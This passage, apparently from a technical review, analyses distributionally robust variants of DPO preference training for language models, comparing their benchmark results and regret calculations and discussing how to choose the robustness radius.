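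On the reasoning benchmark MuSR, however, KLDPO did worse than DPO. On puzzles about where people would look for an object, DPO scored 40% and KLDPO 26%, and on puzzles about assigning people to tasks, DPO scored 35% and KLDPO 24–28%. The scores on murder mysteries were nearly equal. Xu and colleagues emphasise KLDPO's gains in maths, but its loss of 8 to 10 points on MuSR is substantial.

The choice of DPO baseline matters more for the 3B model than for the 1B model. With the 1B model, the two groups' DPO scores are close, at 48% and 51.3% on IFEval and about 8% each on maths. KLDPO scored 53–56% on IFEval, so it keeps some of its advantage over either baseline. With the 3B model, KLDPO reached 74% on IFEval, compared with 55% for the DPO model from Xu and colleagues and 61.5% for the one from Jian and Yang, so the stronger baseline removes only about a third of the gap. In maths, however,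 Jian and Yang's DPO model scored 21.4%, ahead of KLDPO at 19%, Xu and colleagues' DPO model at 8% and WDPO at 6%.

### Robustness or ordinary regularisation

The emotion test is good evidence that DPO loses reward when preferences change, and Sahu and Wells's repetition of the test strengthens that evidence. The regret formula predicts this loss for any method that fits the training preferences. The experiments show that the loss is also visible in text generated by a small model, even when the two objectives are partly compatible.

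The robust methods may work for some reason besides guarding against other preferences, since anything that keeps a policy closer to the reference would also reduce its loss under a large shift. Examples include a larger β, a lower learning rate or fewer training steps. In the ideal case worked out earlier, KLDPO matches plain DPO with β multiplied by (1 + τ)/τ. The table applies this formula to Xu and colleagues' settings.

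| Test | β for all methods | τ for KLDPO | β at which plain DPO would match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.3 to 0.2 |
| ArmoRM, changing weights | 0.01 | 1 and 5 | 0.02 and 0.012 |
| Leaderboard, 1B | 0.01 | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.21 and 0.11 |
| Leaderboard, 3B and 8B | 0.01 | 0.005 and 0.01 | 2.01 and 1.01 |

In the leaderboard test with τ = 0.005, KLDPO corresponds to DPO with a β about 200 times as large as the baseline's. Real training is far from the ideal case, so the exact factor shouldn't be taken literally. But the baseline had a very weak pull towards the reference and KLDPO had a much stronger one, so it would be surprising if KLDPO had not preserved more of the model's abilities.

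The tests use such different values of τ that KLDPO is almost a different method in each. Suppose a batch contains one pair that the policy orders correctly with a margin of 0.1 and one that it orders wrongly with a margin of −0.1. With τ = 5, the second pair gets only 2% more weight than the first, so KLDPO is practically plain DPO, and any clear difference between the two methods is probably due to chance or to much larger margins. With τ = 0.005, the second pair gets about 485 million times as much weight, so the hardest pair in each batch determines almost the whole training step.

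The formula also casts doubt on the explanation for the emotion results. In the two-answer example with β = 0.1, KLDPO with τ = 0.5 would score 0.85 at α = 0.1 and 0.15 at α = 0.9, compared with 0.90 and 0.10 for plain DPO. This improvement under the shift is much too small to produce the stable curves that Xu and colleagues describe, so their result must depend on something outside the ideal case. The policies may have stopped well short of their optimum, or the robust ones may have learned to write texts that are both angry and fearful. Only the second would be a real gain for users whose preferences have changed.

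Xu and colleagues tried early stopping, one simple form of regularisation, with the 1B model on the leaderboard. DPO's IFEval score was 48% after two, four and six epochs, below KLDPO's 53–56%, so stopping at two epochs did not close the gap. However, they report no checkpoint before the second epoch, and Jian and Yang trained for only one epoch.

A fairer experiment would train DPO with several values of β, save checkpoints throughout, and compare each with a robust policy at the same KL divergence from the reference. It would also include the untrained reference policy in the same plot. If the robust policy still earned more reward after the shift, its advantage could not come merely from staying closer to the reference. Neither paper reports this comparison, though it would take little compute with GPT-2 and the judge already exists.

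## When robust training helps and when it stops helping

A robust policy gives up some reward under the training preferences so that it loses less when preferences shift. Whether this is a good trade depends on how likely and how large the shift is, whether any answer suits both the training and deployment populations, and whether the method guards against the kind of shift that occurs.

### When preferences barely change

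The earlier two-answer example gives a simple estimate of how much reward robust training loses when preferences don't change. With β = 0.5, 69% of the training judgements favour C2, and plain DPO writes C2 83% of the time. DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 trains as if only 54% favoured C2, and writes it 59% of the time. If preferences stay the same, the expected reward is 0.569 for DPO-PRO and 0.766 for DPO. If preferences reverse, it is 0.431 for DPO-PRO and 0.234 for DPO. DPO-PRO loses 0.197 in the first case and gains 0.197 in the second, so it has the higher expected reward overall only if a reversal is more likely than not.

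DPO-PRO compares better with DPO when regret is measured on the KL-penalised objective. Its regret is 0.084 without a shift and 0.222 after a reversal, compared with 0 and 0.531 for DPO, so its expected regret is lower once the chance of a reversal exceeds 21%. Kim and colleagues similarly note that they tested only the reward, although the training objective also includes staying near the reference. This is a fair point, but users see only the model's answers, not how close it stays to the reference.

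Robust training's largest measured drop in performance was on the task of writing formulas that determine who gets the maternal health programme's calls. For 190 instructions, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare pairs of formulas based on who would be called. They estimated q, the share of judgements favouring one formula, by asking it ten times per pair. They then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO and with DPO-PRO (ρ = 0.1), and had the same judge compare each model's formulas with those in the dataset. With no added noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With preferences flipped at a rate of 0.3, DPO won 45.0% and DPO-PRO won 63.9%.

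DPO understandably did worse with noisier labels, but DPO-PRO's large improvement is strange. If 90% of the judge's answers on a pair agree, flipping lowers that share to 66%, and DPO-PRO's penalty then lowers it to 51%. Without the flips, the penalty would have lowered it only to 81%. DPO-PRO should therefore have learned almost nothing from the noisy labels, yet it won nearly twice as often. Perhaps the original labels were so poor that learning less from them was an advantage. In a companion paper, Kim and colleagues say that the labels for this task were already very noisy and that extra noise can act as a regulariser. If so, we can't learn much from the "no noise" condition about how much robustness hurts performance when the training preferences are right.

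The companion paper repeated the task with a smaller model, Phi-3 Mini, and the disadvantage of robust training mostly disappeared. Without added noise, DPO won 15.4% of comparisons and DPO-PRO between 13.5% and 17.7%, with no steady pattern in ρ. Even with 500 comparisons per method, the difference between two such win rates would have a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, so these gaps could easily be chance. Kim and colleagues also scored the resulting calls with reward functions people had designed for the task. DPO scored 5,465 and DPO-PRO between 5,531 and 5,797. Every method trained on the labels scored higher after the flips, which is further evidence that the labels were poor.

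UltraFeedback offers a cleaner test because one reward model, Eurus 7B, supplied the training preferences and scored the results. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which Eurus 7B scored the trained policy's answer above the dataset's chosen answer.

| Method | Flip rate 0 | Flip rate 0.3 | Flip rate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.80 | 28.23 | 21.77 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.40 | 29.14 | 21.36 |
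| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.56 | 27.76 | 22.02 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.31 | 27.70 | 23.21 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.20 | 27.04 | 24.06 |

Without flips, DPO-PRO with the largest radius scored 2.6 points lower than DPO, while the two smaller radii appeared to help. At a flip rate of 0.3, DPO beat every DPO-PRO setting, although the text of the first paper claims that DPO-PRO wins at all noise levels. The companion paper corrects this and calls DPO-PRO slightly worse at that level. With GPT-4o-mini as a second judge, DPO was ahead of all three DPO-PRO settings at flip rates of 0 and 0.3, and behind them at 0.6.

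Some of these differences may be due to chance. The policies' average rewards in this test range from about 400 to 924. If Kim and colleagues put scores of that size into the Bradley-Terry formula without rescaling them, almost every preference probability would be 0 or 1. DPO-PRO's penalty would then vanish in the column without flips, and all three settings would be identical to DPO. In that case, the differences of up to 5.4 points between their win rates in that column would be due to chance.

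### Shifts larger than the radius

In the two-answer example, 31% of the training judges prefer C1. With ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO guards against that share rising as high as 46%, but after the reversal it is 69%. Covering the reversal would require ρ = 0.67, but the policy stops learning from the pair once ρ reaches 0.17.

A larger radius cannot solve this problem, because any range that includes a reversal of preferences also includes an even split, at which the policy learns nothing. Robust training can still help when the shift is larger than its radius, with a reward of 0.431 against DPO's 0.234, but the DRO guarantee no longer applies.

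In the UltraFeedback test at a flip rate of 0.6, more than half the labels are flipped, which reverses the majority preference and so goes beyond ordinary label noise. If 90% of the true preference is for one answer, the training data put its share at only 42%. The true share is well outside the set for every ρ in the table, yet all three DPO-PRO settings beat DPO, by up to 2.3 points.

DPO-PRO probably did this by learning less. At this flip rate, every recorded share is between 40% and 60%. With ρ = 0.1, the ideal DPO-PRO policy therefore has a margin of zero on every pair and stays at the reference policy. DPO-PRO's win rate of 24.06% may be close to that of the model before preference training, which the table does not include.

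Jian and Yang varied TPO's radii one at a time with Llama 3.2 1B. The preference radius had the largest effect. Moderate values helped, but very large ones reduced accuracy. Changing the group radius made little difference, while raising the prompt radius from very small values helped until the gains levelled off. The largest preference radius they considered for their main test was 0.2, which limits the policy's implied probability for the recorded winner to 80%. The policy can still learn under this limit, but a radius of 0.2 does not cover a reversed preference.

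### Opposed preferences and compromises

Suppose the developer of the two-answer system expects α, the weight on C1, to end up anywhere between 0 and 0.4. C2 remains the majority's choice throughout this range. The average DPO loss is highest at α = 0.4, where opinion is most divided, so the robust policy fits that population and writes C1 with probability 0.40. For users at α, its average reward is

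0.40 · α + 0.60 · (1 − α) = 0.60 − 0.20 · α

Plain training at α = 0.1 earns 0.832 − 0.664 · α. The robust policy earns less than this whenever α is below 0.5, which includes the whole range it was meant to protect against, and earns more only when α is above 0.5.

The robust policy performs badly even on the penalised objective. Within the guarded range, its regret peaks at 0.128, when α = 0, while plain DPO's never exceeds 0.064. A policy that wrote C1 24% of the time would keep its regret at or below 0.029 across that range. DRO doesn't produce this policy because it minimises the worst loss rather than the worst regret. A divided population produces a high loss under any policy, so it dominates the training objective even though a mistake there loses little reward.

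If the developer guards against every α from 0 to 1, the robust policy chooses between C1 and C2 by a coin flip. This earns 0.5 whatever the users prefer, exactly as the reference policy does. The two populations' rewards for each of these answers add up to one, so no policy can earn more than 0.5 from both.

A third answer, C3, can change this. In the stressed worker's case, C3 might be brief sympathy followed by practical steps. Suppose everyone gives it a reward of 0.6, the reference policy produces each answer a third of the time, and the judges compare all three pairs equally often. The table compares plain DPO with a policy that guards against every α.

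| Answers | β | Plain DPO, no shift | Plain DPO, reversal | Robust policy, any α | Chance of reversal at which both earn the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, C2 | 0.5 | 0.766 | 0.234 | 0.500 | 50% |
| C1, C2, C3 | 0.5 | 0.714 | 0.349 | 0.538 | 48% |
| C1, C2 | 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 50% |
| C1, C2, C3 | 0.01 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 38% |

Even in the most extreme populations, C3 wins 40% of comparisons with the favourite and 65% with the other answer, or just over half overall. The robust policy therefore learns a slight preference for C3. With β = 0.5, this raises C3's probability only from 33% to 38%, so the compromise brings little benefit. With β = 0.01, the policy writes C3 more than 99.9% of the time, and robust training helps if the chance of a reversal is above 38% instead of 50%. A small β makes plain DPO fragile, but it also lets the robust policy strongly favour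 the compromise.

DPO-PRO can miss the compromise because it gives each pair a separate uncertainty budget. Once ρ reaches 0.17, the adversary can make all three preferences an even split, and the policy stays at the reference, which scores 0.533. Separate budgets allow for a population that prefers both C1 and C2 to C3, but no value of α produces one. A set of plausible populations would therefore protect users better than a set of plausible labels for each pair. With either set, the judges need to have seen C3, because a policy cannot learn C3's value from comparisons between C1 and C2.

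### Guarding against the wrong change

TPO has separate parts for changes in groups, prompts and preferences, which makes it possible to test whether each part protects best against its matching shift. Jian and Yang built a benchmark from the Emotion dataset, with six groups found by clustering. For each prompt, they scored eight continuations with the reward 0.2 · anger + 0.8 · fear and used the best and worst as a training pair. For the preference shift, they swapped the two weights. For the group shift, they moved from groups making up between 3% and 40% of the data to equal groups. For the prompt shift, they replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym.

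The table gives the percentage of test pairs that Qwen2.5 0.5B ordered correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Method | No shift | Group shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 86.87 | 81.80 | 83.17 | 82.93 | 82.60 |
| WDPO | 84.87 | 82.72 | 85.08 | 84.01 | 84.21 |
| TPO, group part only | 84.90 | 82.96 | 83.46 | 82.31 | 82.06 |
| TPO, prompt part only | 85.93 | 82.84 | 84.69 | 85.02 | 84.37 |
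| TPO, preference part only | 85.64 | 82.77 | 84.30 | 83.28 | 83.24 |
| TPO, all parts | 86.95 | 84.61 | 85.47 | 85.44 | 85.25 |

Under the preference shift, the part of TPO designed for prompts beat the part designed for preferences, 85.02% to 83.28%. The preference part led plain DPO by only 0.35 points, less than the variation between DPO runs. With Llama 3.2 1B, the prompt part scored 87.3% and the preference part 87.4%. WDPO beat DPO under this shift on Qwen but lost to it on Llama.

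The choice of measure partly explains this. TPO's preference part gives every pair the same target margin. Limiting the margin makes the policy less confident but doesn't change which answer it ranks higher, so in the ideal case accuracy stays the same. Perturbing the prompts can change the ranking by making the policy respond similarly to similar inputs. Jian and Yang would have needed to score the policies' own answers to detect a benefit from lower confidence.

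The preference shift was also mild. DPO's accuracy fell by only four points on Qwen and two on Llama, whereas a policy trained mostly for fear would have ranked most of the new pairs wrongly if fear and anger had been opposed. A continuation that is either angry or fearful probably scores higher than a cheerful one under both sets of weights, so the benchmark provides little evidence about reversed preferences.

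A robust method can also outperform other methods under a shift because it is a better training method in general, rather than because it is robust to the shift. Comparing its advantage with and without the shift helps separate these two explanations.

| Model | TPO's lead over DPO, no shift | TPO's lead over DPO, preference shift |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.1 | 6.2 |
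| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 | 4.6 |

TPO's lead over DPO grew under the preference shift with the Qwen models, as one would expect from a method that protects against the shift. The lead shrank slightly with the Llama models, so TPO's advantage there looks like a general improvement. For Llama 3.2 1B, TPO also did no better than DPO in the worst-served group under the preference shift (81.3% against 81.4%). Oddly, both 3B models did worse than the smaller models when trained with DPO, so weak baselines may account for some of TPO's largest gains.

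In a separate test, Jian and Yang reversed between 10% and 40% of the training labels and kept the test labels clean. When they chose the labels at random, rDPO did best, as expected for a method that assumes random errors. When they reversed the pairs with the largest reward gaps, Dr. DPO did well at low rates, and TPO's preference part beat all the other methods at higher rates. A cap on confidence makes sense here because the wrong labels are on pairs that should have been clear.

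TPO did not seem to damage general abilities. On the six leaderboard benchmarks, Llama 3.2 1B averaged 28.3% with DPO, 28.0% with WDPO, 28.8% with TPO and 29.0% with Dr. DPO. With Llama 3.1 8B, TPO raised the instruction-following score from 75.4% to as much as 79.6%. But TPO reached 77.6% even with the preference radius set to zero, so its other parts account for about half of that gain.

### Do label-only sets reduce over-caution?

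Kim and colleagues argue that robust training is over-cautious because it guards against unlikely prompts and answers. If they are right, then when nothing has shifted, a method that guards only against changes in the labels should lose less than one that guards against changes in the whole record.

Their health task seems to contradict this. Without added noise, Dr. DPO won 40.0% of comparisons, more than DPO-PRO's 35.3%, and Kim and colleagues describe Dr. DPO as guarding the whole data distribution. But it is unclear which method they ran under that name. Their appendix prints the robust loss behind KLDPO, not that of the original Dr. DPO, but the UltraFeedback results fit the original better. The original relies more heavily on the majority, which should help at a flip rate of 0.3, where the majority is still right, and hurt at 0.6, where it is wrong. Dr. DPO was the best method at 0.3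 and the worst at 0.6. If Kim and colleagues used the original, the comparison doesn't test their claim, because that method is not cautious.

TPO's benchmark gives the claim some support. Without a shift, TPO's preference part scored 85.6% on Qwen2.5 0.5B and WDPO scored 84.9%, both below DPO's 86.9%. On Llama 3.2 1B, the preference part scored about 89.8%, WDPO 87.5% and DPO 88.8%. In a training run with Llama 3.2 1B, the label-only preference part added about one minute, while perturbing the prompts added about ten.

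But on Qwen, the label-only method protected less against the preference shift than WDPO did. A label-only set can also still be far too cautious. On UltraFeedback, DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 lost to plain DPO at flip rates of 0 and 0.3, and in the three-answer example it can give up a compromise that every population would accept. Letting the opponent change only the labels removes one source of excess caution, but the developer still has to choose a sensible radius.

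### Choosing the radius without test data

Jian and Yang chose TPO's radii by accuracy on validation data with the same preferences as the training data. This method finds the amount of regularisation that works best when preferences don't shift. With unlimited data and a flexible policy, it would favour a radius of zero, however large the shift at deployment. They acknowledge having no principled rule for choosing the radii.

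Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, provide a starting point. They study decisions such as how much stock to order, and bound the excess loss in the new environment when the training and deployment distributions are a Wasserstein distance D apart. Two terms in the bound depend on the radius r:

L · max(D − r, 0) + [worst loss within r of the training data − loss on the training data]

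L is the fastest rate at which the loss can rise as the data move. The term in square brackets applies to the best decision in the training environment. As r grows, the first term falls until the set covers the shift, while the second keeps rising or stays level.

Robustness improves the bound only if the second term, the worst-case loss, rises more slowly than the full rate L as the radius r increases. If it rises at rate L, the sum is L · max(D, r), so increasing r leaves the bound unchanged until r reaches D and makes it worse after that. This happens in a simple example from Li and colleagues, where robust training makes the same decision as ordinary training for every radius below 1.

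For a developer who knows the size of the shift but not its direction, Li and colleagues set r = D, the smallest radius that is sure to cover the shift. They tested this on a simulated shop that stocks two products, changing demand in 500 random directions. The robust orders gave extra protection to the product whose shortages cost more. This helped a lot when demand for that product rose, but could hurt when demand for the other rose.

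If the developer knows the direction of the shift but not its size, they start from a guess at the shifted distribution. DRO sets its radius to reach that guess, but then also guards against equally large shifts in every other direction. Robust satisficing has no radius. It starts from a tolerated loss, here the loss of the ordinary solution under the guessed shift, and finds the decision whose loss rises above that level most slowly as the data move away from the training distribution. A theoretical comparison of the two methods favours robust satisficing when the guessed shift is much too small, but doesn't settle which is better when the guessed shift is large enough to cover the real one.

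In a second simulation, with ten shops and rising demand, both robust methods generally beat ordinary training when the guess was too small. When the guess was too large and early orders were cheap, DRO led to such large orders that it did considerably worse than ordinary training.

None of these tests involved language models, but a developer could apply the same idea to DPO-PRO. Past changes in preference may indicate how large the next one will be, even if they don't show its direction. The developer would keep a fixed set of answer pairs and ask a new sample of users to judge them before each release. If the share preferring one answer moves from q to p, the radius that just covers the change is

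ρ = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q))

A move of ten percentage points from 69% gives ρ = 0.05, and the same move from 90% gives 0.11. Sampling error inflates the estimate of ρ by about 2/k, where k is the number of judgements per pair in each round. With ten judgements, this adds 0.2, twice the radius in most of the calculations above. The developer has to subtract this inflation and average over many pairs.

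With a series of such measurements, one can also choose whether the radius should cover typical or extreme shifts. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) sets the radius near a high quantile of forecast errors and adds a penalty to stop it growing needlessly. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) checks how often the worst-case loss is at least as large as the loss on held-out outcomes, and extends the range of radii until that frequency reaches a target. For preferences, the held-out outcomes would have to be later rounds of judgements, because held-out labels from the training round would measure only sampling error.

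A policy can switch to favouring the other answer only if its training uses knowledge of which way preferences will shift. Suppose the developer in the two-answer example expects opinion to move towards C1 and trains for α = 0.7. The policy then writes C1 69% of the time. If α turns out to be 0.9, it scores 0.652, compared with 0.5 for the coin flip, even though the developer underestimated the shift. If preferences don't change, it scores only 0.348. The developer therefore needs good evidence of the direction, such as a sample of judgements from the new users, before relying on it.
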